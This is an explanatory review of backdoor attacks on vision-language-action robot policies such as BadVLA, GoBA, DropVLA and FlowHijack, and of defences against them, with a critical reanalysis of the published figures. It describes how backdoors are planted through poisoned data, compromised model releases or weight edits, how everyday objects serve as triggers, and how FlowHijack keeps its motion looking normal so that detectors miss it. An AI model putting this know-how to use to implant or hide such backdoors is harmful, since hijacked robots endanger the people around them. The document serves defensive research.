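# Detecting backdoors in robot policies when the malicious actions move like normal ones

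## How robot policies can hide a backdoor, and where a defence can look

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, an instruction and the state of the robot's joints into movements. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in such a model, usually during training, that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a coloured patch in the camera image, a word in the instruction or an object on the table. A backdoored policy performs about as well as a clean one until the trigger appears. The robot may then fail at its task, let go of what it is holding or pick up an object it wasn't asked to pick up.

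Computer scientists have studied backdoors in image classifiers since at least 2017. A classifier gives one right or wrong answer per image, whereas a robot policy produces a long series of movements, and many different series can complete the same task. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* that robot training data therefore contain no single correct trajectory, which leaves a defender without a fixed answer to compare against. Some attacks published in 2026 exploit this. They use everyday objects as triggers and keep the speed and smoothness of normal motion, so a person standing next to the robot would notice little.

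### From camera image to movement

Most of the policies in this literature are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers build them by taking a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The model receives one or more camera images, a written instruction and often the angles of the robot's joints. For a single arm, it typically returns seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model runs again.

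Many policies output a short sequence of future movements at once, called an action chunk. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence that outputs chunks of 50 steps. At the model's top rate of 50 steps per second, each chunk covers one second of motion. Chunking helps a defender because the planned movements are available as numbers before the arm starts to carry them out.

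Models differ in how they produce these numbers. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters that handles movement as if it were text. It divides the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token, the unit in which a language model processes text. It then generates the seven tokens one after the other, which is slow. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* that a single step takes 0.33 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a chunk of eight steps, or 56 tokens, would take more than two and a half seconds, so the original OpenVLA outputs one step at a time.

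The revised version by Kim and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens and computes a whole chunk of them in a single pass. Average success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. OpenVLA-OFT matters here mainly because researchers have since used it to test backdoor detectors. It doesn't use flow matching, as π0 does, so results on it may not hold for π0.

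### Flow matching

The π0 family generates actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action chunk in small steps. Let $A$ be the finished chunk, $\varepsilon$ a block of noise of the same size, and $\tau$ the flow time, which tracks progress from noise (0) to finished chunk (1). The arm carries out the chunk only after $\tau$ reaches 1, so flow time is separate from the time the arm takes to move.

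During training, developers mix a demonstrated chunk with noise:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated action. In between it moves along a straight line, and its rate of change is the target velocity:

$$u = \frac{dA^{\tau}}{d\tau} = A - \varepsilon$$

A network $v_\theta$ receives the half-formed action, the flow time and the observation $o$ (images, instruction and joint state). Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and $u$. The result is a velocity field, a function that gives the direction and distance in which a half-formed action should move at each point of flow time. To produce a new action, the policy draws fresh noise and adds up small moves of size $\delta$:

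$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

Black and colleagues take ten steps of 0.1. Their paper prints the target velocity as noise minus action, which would drive the sum away from the action. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives it as action minus noise, which fits the other equations.

Suppose an action is a single number, the noise is 0.2 and the right action is 1.0. The target velocity is then 0.8, and each of the ten steps adds 0.08. The value goes from 0.2 to 0.28, then to 0.36, and reaches 0.6 after five steps and 1.0 after ten. If the noise were −0.5, the target velocity would be 1.5 and the value would still end at 1.0.

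The size of the velocity therefore depends on both the noise and the action, and it is not the robot's physical speed. Even when the arm should stand still, the policy needs a velocity to turn the noise into the value that means "stand still". A detector that compares velocities between two runs has to allow for the noise each run started from.

Real generation is more complicated than the example, which assumes that the final action is already settled. Suppose the demonstrations for a scene contain two equally common actions, 1.0 and −1.0. At the start, the noise doesn't indicate which one applies, so the prediction with the smallest average error points towards their mean, 0. From noise of 0.2, the first velocity is therefore −0.2. The field turns only later in flow time, pushing the value out to 1.0. The shape of this bent path contains information that the finished chunk does not. The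 term generative dynamics refers to the whole path from noise to action, together with the velocity field at every flow time.

In π0, a vision-language backbone of three billion parameters processes the images and the instruction once per chunk, and the model stores the result. An action expert of 300 million parameters then runs once for each of the ten steps. Anyone with access to the running model can therefore record the backbone's representation of the scene and, separately, how the action changes from step to step.

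### How a backdoor reaches a user

Few robot users train a VLA model from scratch. *OpenVLA*'s weights are free to download from the model-sharing site HuggingFace, and its developers showed that users can adapt the model on consumer graphics cards. This openness made the field accessible, but it also means that several parties may have handled the model on a given robot, and researchers have described a way to plant a backdoor at almost every stage.

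Zhou, Xiao and colleagues consider an attacker who only publishes a dataset, so that whoever trains on it builds the backdoor into their own model. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, consider customers who outsource expensive training. An and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a compromised model, presented as a high-performance variant, which other developers build on. *FlipVLA* (2026) implanted a backdoor after training by altering the model's stored weights, and success on runs without the trigger stayed within 0.75 percentage points of the original model's. Complete records of the training data would not have revealed that change.

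Testing a policy before using it can miss a backdoor, because a backdoored policy can perform about as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues tested their backdoored π0 without the trigger on four sets of LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 87.3%, 95.5%, 99.1% and 97.5% of runs, compared with 85.2%, 95.8%, 98.8% and 96.8% for the clean model.

*TMT* (2026), which proposes a detector for VLA policies, makes realistic assumptions about what a defender can work with. The defender has recordings of the policy working without the trigger and can inspect the model's internal state while it runs, but has no description of the trigger, no examples of triggered behaviour and no clean copy of the same model. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned π0 can usually get the original π0 too, but the original has not had the same fine-tuning, so a difference between the two is weak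 evidence of a backdoor.

Even the assumption that the user has recordings without the trigger is stronger than it seems. If the trigger is a bright patch, a person can check that no patch is in view. But a scene trigger is an ordinary part of the scene, such as an upside-down cup, which may well have been on the counter while the user was recording "normal" behaviour. Some triggers never appear in the picture. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists triggers in the instruction's wording and the robot's state, as well as in image pixels and physical objects.

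### What three attacks make a robot do

BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA recur throughout the research on detection, and they leave a defender quite different things to observe.

In BadVLA, the trigger is a patch in the camera image or a visible object such as a red mug, and it disrupts the task when it appears. The attacker only wants the task to fail, so the robot may simply move away from the objects it should be handling.

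GoBA, an attack by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, uses a physical object as its trigger. In the main experiments, this object is a box with a toxicity label. When the box is in the scene, the robot ignores its instruction, picks up the box and puts it on the right side of the work surface.

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a backdoor that makes the gripper open when a trigger appears, such as a red dot in the image. A robot carrying an object then drops it, although the rest of its movement may still follow the instruction.

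The survey sorts such effects into untargeted deviation, targeted hijacking and gradual drift. BadVLA is untargeted and GoBA is targeted. *AttackVLA* (2025) adds a longer form of hijacking, in which the trigger sets off a predefined sequence of actions. DropVLA is harder to classify because it makes the gripper open, a normal movement that also ends every successful delivery of an object, and only the timing is wrong.

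### Smooth motion towards the wrong goal

Kinematics describes motion by position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), not by purpose. This is a large part of why these attacks are hard to detect.

*TMT* documents a case in which a real robot arm was told to "pick up the carrot and place it in the pot". In the normal run, it did so. In the other run, the scene contained an eggplant, the trigger, and the robot instead grasped a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. Both runs used the same basic movements of reaching, closing the gripper, lifting and carrying.

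If the carrot is 30 centimetres to the left of the hand and the knife is 30 centimetres to the right, a reach for either can have exactly the same profile of speed, acceleration and jerk. A detector that receives only those quantities then gets the same input for both reaches, so no threshold can separate them. To tell them apart, it would also need either the instruction and the positions of the objects, or some access to how the policy chose its target.

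A kinematically matched attack is one whose malicious motion resembles normal motion in properties such as speed and smoothness. FlowHijack, for instance, is designed to keep the speed of normal motion. An attack can match normal motion closely and still completely fail to serve the user's goal. *TMT* describes GoBA's behaviour as locally coherent, which fits the recorded examples but isn't a measurement of the robot's speed or jerk.

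A detector of unusual motion can also raise false alarms. An unfamiliar task or an obstacle in the usual path can produce motion unlike anything in the reference recordings, even when there is no attacker and the robot is doing what it was told.

### Input, motion and internal state

Defences can intervene at three points between the camera and the arm.

A defender can filter the policy's inputs by compressing the image or adding noise, to try to destroy the trigger while leaving the scene usable. Another form of input filtering perturbs the input several times and checks whether the policy's output responds suspiciously. Filtering works better when the trigger is a small artificial pattern than when it is an upside-down cup. A policy that handles cups has to recognise them, so a filter strong enough to stop the cup from triggering the backdoor would probably also stop the policy from doing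 its task.

Trajectory anomaly detection examines the policy's output, either the robot's motion or the chunk of predicted actions. It needs a reference for normal behaviour but no access to the model's internals, so it is the natural choice for a policy that runs on someone else's server. Its weakness is that malicious actions can move like normal ones, as in the example of the carrot and the knife.

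Activation inspection examines a policy's internal state, the numbers that the layers of the network pass to one another. A trigger may leave traces there even if the resulting motion looks ordinary. In a token-based policy, a defender can also see how probability is spread over the 256 bins. A flow-matching policy has no bins, but a defender can inspect its half-formed actions and the velocity at each step. OpenVLA-OFT has no half-formed actions or velocities because it computes its chunk in one pass. A method that relies on one of these signals may therefore not apply to another type of policy.

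A user can also try to repair the model instead of monitoring it. *TMT* retrains a copy of the model to act the same way in triggered scenes as in normal ones, so the user must already have triggered scenes.

### LIBERO and the measures of success

Most of the experiments take place in LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated manipulation tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each task comes with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. Backdoor research mostly uses four sets of ten tasks:

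- LIBERO-Spatial asks the robot to put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls that differ only in where they stand.
- LIBERO-Object asks for a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks, such as putting both the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket.

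The simulator determines success by checking conditions, such as whether a drawer is open or an object is in the basket. This makes thousands of runs practical, but a clumsy grasp and a hijacked robot both count as failures unless the researchers add a separate check. Simulated scenes are also tidier than real kitchens, so a detector that raises few false alarms in LIBERO may raise more in a home.

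The attack success rate is the share of triggered runs in which the attacker succeeds, but papers define success differently. GoBA, by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, shows how much the definition can change the rate. With the trigger present, the backdoored OpenVLA failed its instructed LIBERO-Object task in 99.5% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in only 63.1%. In another 35.3%, it went for the box but did not complete the attacker's goal. The backdoored π0 failed its instructed task in 100% of runs and completed the attacker's goal in 98.1%.

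*BadVLA* scores its attack by multiplying the fraction of task success it removes when the trigger is present by the fraction it preserves when the trigger is absent. On LIBERO-10, with a patch as the trigger, the backdoored model never succeeded when the patch was present. Without the patch it succeeded 95.0% of the time, against 96.7% for the clean model. The reported 98.2% is therefore 95.0 divided by 96.7, not a share of runs. Xu and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance. With visual triggers, their attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in simulation. On a real arm, where they used a separate physical definition of success, it succeeded in 20% of 200 trials.

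A detector's detection rate is the share of triggered runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a run. Suppose a detector gives two triggered runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal runs scores of 0.5 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, it flags one triggered run and no normal runs. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags both triggered runs but also one normal run.

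The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered run scores higher than a random normal one. In the example, the triggered run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 0 means the scores separate the runs perfectly but in the wrong direction, with every triggered run rated more normal than every normal run. (*LIBERO* uses the same name for an unrelated measure of learning over time.) A high AUC does not guarantee a useful detector, because someone still has to choose a threshold in advance, and without triggered examples they must choose it from normal runs alone.

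The rates also depend on whether they are measured per run or per chunk. *TMT* measures them per run, and counts a run as flagged if the alarm goes off at any point in it. If a detector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each time the policy produces a chunk, and a run takes 50 chunks, then about 5% of normal runs will contain a false alarm if the errors are independent.

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare triggers are. If a detector with that rate catches 80% of triggered runs, and the robot meets the trigger once in a thousand runs, then over 100,000 runs the detector would catch 80 of the 100 triggered runs and stop the robot 4,995 times when no trigger was present. That is about 62 false alarms for every correct detection.

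## FlowHijack: an attack that keeps the speed of normal motion

The reaches for the carrot and the knife could match only because both objects were equally far from the hand. An and colleagues designed FlowHijack to make malicious motions resemble normal ones in any scene. They attacked π0 and tested the attack in LIBERO and on a real arm. In their abstract for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, they call the malicious actions "behaviorally indistinguishable from normal actions". Their measurements support a weaker claim, partly because they never ran a trained detector.

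### What the attack leaves to observe

The triggers are ordinary things that people would be unlikely to remove from a kitchen or an office. Some are the state of an object unrelated to the task, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. Others are in the background: a potted plant, a white bag, a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. An and colleagues avoided triggers in the instruction because π0 depends little on the wording. When they deleted "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate", the clean model still put the bowl on the plate. A monitor that checks only the instruction would miss these triggers.

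The backdoor is specific to the orientation of the trigger object. On LIBERO-Goal, an upside-down cup made the robot fail in at least 95% of runs, in three different positions and at sizes from half to twice the usual. With the same cup upright or on its side, the robot failed in about 10%. A user may therefore watch the robot work next to the upright cup for weeks without learning that turning it over triggers the backdoor.

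The fixed-pose version of the attack sends the arm to one position and holds it there. The small-offset version adds a slight, constant error to the normal movement, so the robot reaches for the right object and misses. To a user, this looks like a robot that is not very good at picking things up.

Both versions redirect the action early in flow time, when it is still mostly noise and its coarse direction is being settled. In the earlier example with two equally common actions, 1.0 and −1.0, a small push at the start could determine which one the value ends at. An and colleagues argue that the remaining steps enlarge the early error, and that the backdoor is very hard to find by examining the velocity field. They don't report the field step by step, so we don't know whether the later steps carry traces of the redirection.

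FlowHijack also includes a penalty that keeps the magnitude of the velocity field near normal. If $o$ is a scene without the trigger and $o^{+}$ the same scene with it, then

$$\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o^{+}, \tau)\rVert \approx \lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)\rVert$$

The bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared components. Vectors of equal length can point in different directions. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, because 9 + 16 = 25, but they point 53 degrees apart and their tips are about 4.5 apart. A detector that records only lengths can't distinguish them, though one that records the whole vector could if the defender has a normal vector for the same scene to compare with.

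For a single arm, an action chunk of 50 steps with seven numbers per step has 350 components. Fixing the length of this vector removes only one degree of freedom.

Matching the length doesn't necessarily match the arm's speed either. In the earlier one-number example, a velocity of 0.8 took the value from 0.2 to 1.0. A velocity of −0.8 has the same magnitude but would take it to −0.6. If the number is the distance the hand moves, the second movement is 40% shorter than the first. Researchers have to measure the arm's motion to know whether it keeps a normal speed.

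### How many failures the trigger causes

An and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attacker. With an object's state as the trigger, the robot failed in the following percentages of runs:

| LIBERO set | Clean π0, no trigger | Fixed pose, no trigger | Fixed pose, trigger | Small offset, no trigger | Small offset, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 14.8 | 17.8 | 57.8 | 17.2 | 64.4 |
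| Goal | 4.2 | 6.0 | 100 | 2.2 | 100 |
| Object | 1.2 | 2.0 | 71.1 | 1.2 | 73.1 |
| Spatial | 3.2 | 4.2 | 73.3 | 4.0 | 91.1 |

With a trigger in the background, the small-offset attack reached 88.9% on LIBERO-Long, 66.7% on LIBERO-Object and 100% on the other two sets.

The definition matters most on LIBERO-Long. The small-offset model fails 17.2% of those tasks with no trigger in view, so a trigger that did nothing would still have an attack success rate of about 17%. If ordinary failures and the backdoor act independently, correcting for those failures lowers the attack success rate from 64.4% to (64.4 − 17.2) / (100 − 17.2), or 57%. The same correction lowers the fixed-pose attack's rate from 57.8% to 49%. It changes little on the other three sets.

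Low attack success rates also need correcting for the model's normal failures. An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0 for comparison, and with an object-state trigger the attack success rate was 11.2% on LIBERO-Goal. That model fails 5.6% of these tasks without the trigger, so the trigger had hardly any effect.

The distortion can be much larger on real robots, which fail more often. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy without a backdoor on three tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in only 29.3% of runs. By An and colleagues' definition, that policy would have an attack success rate of about 71% without any attack. Zhou, Wei and colleagues avoid this by scoring their attack relative to the clean policy's success.

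One result doesn't fit the stated definition of attack success rate. An and colleagues also trained a version of the model without the part that implants the malicious behaviour, and they report a 0% attack success rate for it on all four sets. This version failed 15.6% of LIBERO-Long tasks without the trigger, so by their definition it must have completed every task with the trigger. Many of the paper's rates are multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 triggered runs per setting. At a failure rate of 15.6%, the chance of 45 successes in a row is about one in 2,000. Perhaps the researchers excluded ordinary failures from the attack success rate, either in this comparison or throughout the paper. If they did so throughout, the LIBERO-Long figures need no correction.

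An and colleagues probably took the success rates in the clean model's column from a published source instead of running that model alongside their own. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists exactly the same four rates for π0 and labels them as published evaluations whose protocols may differ. The GoBA paper lists them too. Small differences between the clean and backdoored models, such as a gain of two percentage points on LIBERO-Goal, therefore mean little.

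It would be more useful to compare against the clean π0 with the trigger in view, since an open drawer or an extra cup could get in the way. An and colleagues don't report this test, but other experiments suggest that an extra object alone does little harm. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests, adding a blue mug lowered the success rate of a clean π0.5, the successor of π0, by at most 0.8 percentage points on any LIBERO set. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that π0's success rate fell only marginally when they added confusing objects. It fell from 94.2% to 70.4% across all layout changes, which also included moving the objects the robot had to handle. FlowHijack's 100% on LIBERO-Goal is far too high for clutter to explain. The 10% failure rate with an upright cup is harder to interpret, because the cup may have been in the way or may have partly set off the backdoor.

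### A filter on where the motion ends

An and colleagues also state that FlowHijack withstands JPEG compression and added noise. This is plausible for a trigger like an upside-down cup, but they give no table, success rates or compression levels to support it.

They do report figures for a filter on the motion's end point. It rejects a trajectory if the final position is further from the target than a set distance. The starting values match the LIBERO-Goal results with an object-state trigger. The attack success rates were:

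| Largest distance allowed | Fixed pose | Small offset |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 m | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| 0.5 m | 51.1% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 m | 17.8% | 82.2% |

These rates can't follow the paper's definition, since a robot stopped by the filter also fails its task. They make sense only as the share of triggered runs that fail without setting off the filter. On that reading, the 0.1 m filter caught about 82% of fixed-pose runs and 18% of small-offset runs. If there were 45 runs of each, the 95% intervals for the share that got through are roughly 9% to 31% and 69% to 91%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

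The filter with the 0.1 m limit barely reduced success without the trigger, from 94.0% to 93.6% for the fixed-pose model and from 97.8% to 97.1% for the small-offset model. Changes of this size may be noise, because the fixed-pose model's success rose slightly with the 1.0 m filter, and a filter can't make a robot better at its task.

That means a stricter limit might still work, but An and colleagues did not report one. A robot can miss the rim of a bowl by two or three centimetres, so a ten-centimetre limit was unlikely to catch such a miss. A three-centimetre limit might catch more, but it would probably also reject good runs, because a robot can hold a bowl at any point on its rim, and those points may be well over three centimetres apart.

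The larger problem is that the filter needs the position of the correct target. A simulator has the coordinates of every object, but in a home some other system would have to interpret the instruction, find the right object in the camera image and work out where the hand should finish. For "put the bowl on the plate", the right place is the bowl during the first half of the task and the plate during the second. For "open the middle drawer", it depends on how far the drawer should open. This other system must not share the backdoor, so it can't use the policy's own vision-language backbone. A user who had such a system would already have solved a good part of the robot's task without the policy.

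A check on the final position also comes after the arm has moved, which is too late to stop the robot from picking up a knife. A defender could instead check the end of each planned chunk, but would then need to know the correct intermediate position for every second of the task.

An end-point filter also flags wrong destinations whatever their cause. When Fei and colleagues changed the target in the instruction, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to move toward the original object. The filter would stop those runs too, although no attacker was involved. Stopping them is good for safety, but an alarm is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

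The results at the loosest setting are odd because four of the apparent 45 small-offset runs ended more than a metre from the target. LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda arm, and the real arm has a maximum reach of 855 millimetres (Franka Emika, 2019). Two reachable points can be more than a metre apart if they are on opposite sides of the robot, but a tabletop task rarely involves such a distance. Either a few runs went badly astray or the distances are not in metres.

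### Fine-tuning on clean data

Users often train a downloaded policy further on their own recordings, which might weaken a hidden backdoor. An and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on clean data. On LIBERO-Goal, attack success was still 100% after 1,000 steps, then fell to 86.7% after 3,000, 69.8% after 5,000 and 67.7% after 10,000. On LIBERO-Spatial, it started at 73.3% and was 55.6% after 10,000 steps. Most of the decline came in the first 5,000 steps, and the next 5,000 removed only two or three percentage points more. Task success without the trigger hardly changed, so the user would have had no sign of the backdoor or that it was weakening.

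The starting values match only those of the fixed-pose attack with an object-state trigger. So An and colleagues seem not to have fine-tuned the small-offset model, which mostly evades their filter.

Clean fine-tuning has quite different effects on other attacks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues compared BadVLA with INFUSE, an attack they designed to survive fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, BadVLA scored 31.7% on OpenVLA and 45.2% on π0.5, whereas INFUSE scored 95.3% and 85.9%. Huang and colleagues studied an attack that makes the robot carry out a complete task chosen by the attacker. Clean fine-tuning reduced its success from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. They counted only runs in which the robot finished the attacker's task, so ordinary clumsiness can't inflate these figures.

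The same thing happens with image classifiers. *TARE*, a 2026 study of the downsides of backdoor defences, applied one fine-tuning defence to two collections of backdoored models that differed in how the backdoors were inserted. It reports that the attack success rate afterwards averaged 1.5% in one collection and 36.9% in the other. A user who doesn't know how the attacker inserted the backdoor can't tell which result to expect.

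More aggressive fine-tuning is better at removing backdoors, but it can ruin the model. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested backdoors in world models, which predict how an environment will respond and which developers use to train a controller. After gentle fine-tuning, the controller scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. At a learning rate 30 times higher, the gap disappeared and the scores were 648 and 670. But when the world model had never contained a backdoor, the score was only 156 at the higher rate, compared with 957 after gentle fine-tuning.

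Robot policies can break in the same way. *TrustVLA* (2026) applied fine-pruning to a policy with the INFUSE backdoor. Fine-pruning removes parts of a network according to their activation and then retrains the rest. Afterward, the policy failed all 500 LIBERO-Spatial runs in which the trigger was absent. After a milder repair of the parameters, the attack's average success rate was still 60.1% across the four LIBERO sets.

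Fine-tuning works much better when the user can include the trigger in the training data. The repair in *TMT* raised task success in triggered scenes to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and changed success in normal scenes by no more than 2.2%. But a user who knows that the trigger is a cup could also avoid the attack by removing the cup from the scene.

### The evidence for stealth

Two figures support the claim that FlowHijack's motion looks normal. In one, An and colleagues plotted the generated velocity fields after reducing them to a few dimensions. The points for normal actions and the full attack overlap considerably, while those for attacks without the magnitude penalty form a separate group.

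Overlap in such a plot is weak evidence that the two groups of actions can't be separated. Suppose the third coordinate is 0 for all normal actions and 1 for all malicious ones. A plot of the first two coordinates can show complete overlap, even though a threshold of 0.5 on the third would separate the groups perfectly. An and colleagues give no AUC or other measure of how well a detector could separate the full vectors. *TMT* has similar plots for three other attacks, made from the policy's input tokens. The groups overlap in those plots too, but its detector still caught most of the triggered runs.

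The other figure shows the speed of the robot's hand in a single task, putting a bowl on a plate. With the clean model, the hand's speed rises and falls smoothly and peaks at 6 to 7 metres per second. The small-offset attack produces nearly the same curve. Without the magnitude penalty, the hand's speed under attack jumps up and down and exceeds 20 metres per second.

A Panda arm can't move at any of these speeds. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* sets the limit at 1.7 metres per second for the Panda and 3.0 for the newer Research 3. The Franka Emika datasheet gives speeds of up to 2 metres per second. At 6.5 metres per second, the hand would cover the arm's full reach in 0.13 seconds. The controller aborts any motion whose commanded speed exceeds the limit, so it would have stopped a real arm running the clean model too.

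The most likely explanation is an error in the units or scale. If the same error affects all three curves, their shapes are still comparable, and the attack does resemble the normal run. But the plot can't support the claim that the speeds stay in a safe range, and a defender can't use it to set a speed threshold. Such an error might also explain why some runs in the end-point test finished more than a metre from the target.

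Even with the right units, the figure would cover one task, apparently with one run per condition, and it includes no measurements of acceleration or jerk. It also omits the fixed-pose attack, which a simple speed monitor might well detect because the arm stops halfway through a task when it should be moving. An and colleagues present speed evidence for the small-offset attack and fine-tuning evidence for the fixed-pose attack, so they have not shown that any one version both moves normally and survives fine-tuning.

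The results show that the magnitude penalty lowers attack success very little. On LIBERO-Long, the attack succeeded 64.4% of the time with the penalty and 66.7% without it. On LIBERO-Object, the difference was 0.2 percentage points. Both versions reached 100% on the other two sets, although the main results give 91.1% for what seems to be the same model on LIBERO-Spatial.

An and colleagues tested the attack on a real arm, a Franka Panda with two cameras, in a desktop scene and a kitchen scene with five tasks each. They write that the clean model had a high success rate and that the backdoored models consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no rates or number of trials. They also give no speeds, so the tests leave the question of speed open. In one example of the small-offset attack, with a white bag in the background, the hand drifted and hovered away from the ink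 bottle it should have picked up. In another, with a lid on a nearby cup, the gripper stopped short of a bowl's rim and closed on air. These cases show that the attack can work outside a simulator, but not how often it does. DropVLA did far worse on a real arm than in simulation, although by a different definition of success, so the simulated rates may not carry over to real arms.

A gripper that measures its own opening can also detect that it has closed on air, so a monitor for failed grasps could stop the robot after a few attempts. The monitor would not show whether a backdoor or ordinary grasping errors caused the failures.

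An and colleagues didn't test FlowHijack against a kinematic detector in the main text or the nine appendices, although their conclusion says the attack bypasses such detectors. They trained no model on normal trajectories and report no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their only test on the robot's motion is the end-point filter, which ignores how the arm gets to its final position. They didn't test a detector on π0's activations either. *TMT* later compared its own detector with ten others, but only on the attacks BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA.

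## Filtering the input: compression, noise and perturbation tests

An and colleagues state that FlowHijack withstands JPEG compression and added noise, but they published no figures to support this. Other researchers tested both filters against BadVLA and INFUSE, and neither filter stopped either attack. Those tests used a patch and a mug as triggers, so the results only partly apply to an upside-down cup.

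### What compression and noise do to an image

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from a uniform tone to fine stripes and checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with the largest steps for the fine patterns. With a step of 50, a strength of 12 becomes 0 and a strength of 430 becomes 450. Lower quality settings use larger steps. A trigger made of faint, pixel-sized changes can therefore vanish while the bowl and the plate stay recognisable.

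The other filter adds a random number to every pixel to try to mask the trigger. The strongest noise in these tests had a standard deviation of 0.08. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 20 levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Neither JPEG compression nor added noise does much to hide a solid patch, such as a white one on a brown table. JPEG preserves uniform tones well, and noise averages out over the patch. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch that covers 1% of the area has about 500 pixels, so noise of 0.08 typically shifts its average brightness by only about 0.08/√500 = 0.004.

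### Results on BadVLA and INFUSE

*BadVLA* reports results for both filters, JPEG compression and noise, on the four LIBERO sets. The attack's average success rate was 98.8% without a filter, 97.7% at JPEG quality 20, the strongest compression, and 94.1% with the strongest noise. The success rates without a filter match those for the patch trigger, so these tests probably did not include the red mug, which also served as a trigger.

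The drop to 94.1% comes from the scoring formula, which lowers the attack's score when noise makes the robot worse at its normal work. If the robot never succeeds when the trigger is present, the score is the backdoored model's success rate without the trigger divided by the clean model's, capped at 100%. On LIBERO-Object with the strongest noise, the backdoored model succeeded in 86.7% of runs without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for the clean model. Dividing the two gives 88.2%, which matches the published score, and the same division reproduces the other scores at that noise level. The figures give no sign that noise helped the robot succeed in any run with the trigger.

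*TrustVLA* includes the same two filters as baselines for its own defence, at the same strengths, with 500 runs per setting. Its score is the share of the filtered model's normal success that the trigger takes away, so damage to normal performance can't make a filter look effective. Both attacks scored 100% on all four sets, with either filter. The table gives the percentage of runs without the trigger that succeeded:

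| Attack and filter | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, no filter | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| BadVLA, JPEG | 96.4 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 91.4 |
| BadVLA, noise | 96.0 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 85.0 |
| INFUSE, no filter | 97.6 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 92.6 |
| INFUSE, JPEG | 97.6 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
| INFUSE, noise | 97.8 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 85.0 |

With the trigger present, none of the 8,000 filtered runs succeeded. The filters also reduced performance on the longer tasks, where noise lowered BadVLA's normal success rate by nine percentage points.

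Zhou, Wei and colleagues had found a slightly larger effect when they tested their own attack, INFUSE, with a blue mug as the trigger. Its score fell from 95.3% to 87.5% at JPEG quality 20 and to 91.5% with the strongest noise. They calculate the score with BadVLA's formula, so part of the drop again reflects worse performance without the trigger. Calculated from the averages, the robot's success rate with the mug in view was roughly 3% with no filter, about 7% with the strongest compression, and 3% to 4% with the strongest noise. Compression may have weakened the trigger a little, but the robot still failed more than nine times out of ten.

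The designers of two attacks and a competing defence ran all these tests, and they had reason to expect filters to fail. That might have influenced which filters they chose, but it is unlikely to explain the results for compression and noise, since both are simple to apply and failed almost completely.

### A robust patch and a real cup

BadVLA's patch survives filtering because the model has learned to recognise it under varied conditions. *BadVLA* reports that moving the patch made little difference, and that a patch covering only 1% of the image still worked, though less reliably. The patch also greatly changes how the backdoored model represents a scene. The cosine similarity between the representations with and without the patch (1 means the two vectors point in the same direction) was 0.98 before the backdoor was added and 0.21 afterwards. A filter would have to remove enough of the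 patch to make the two representations similar again.

In principle, a better filter could do this. The patch isn't part of the task, so a defender who found it could paint over it without removing any information the robot needs.

A scene trigger such as an upside-down cup is harder to filter out because it is a real object in the workspace. If a filter deletes the cup from the image, the arm may knock it over. If the trigger is a person in a plaid shirt, deleting it hides a person from a moving robot. A filter could try to keep the cup in the image and hide only its orientation, but a robot that picks up cups needs to know their orientation.

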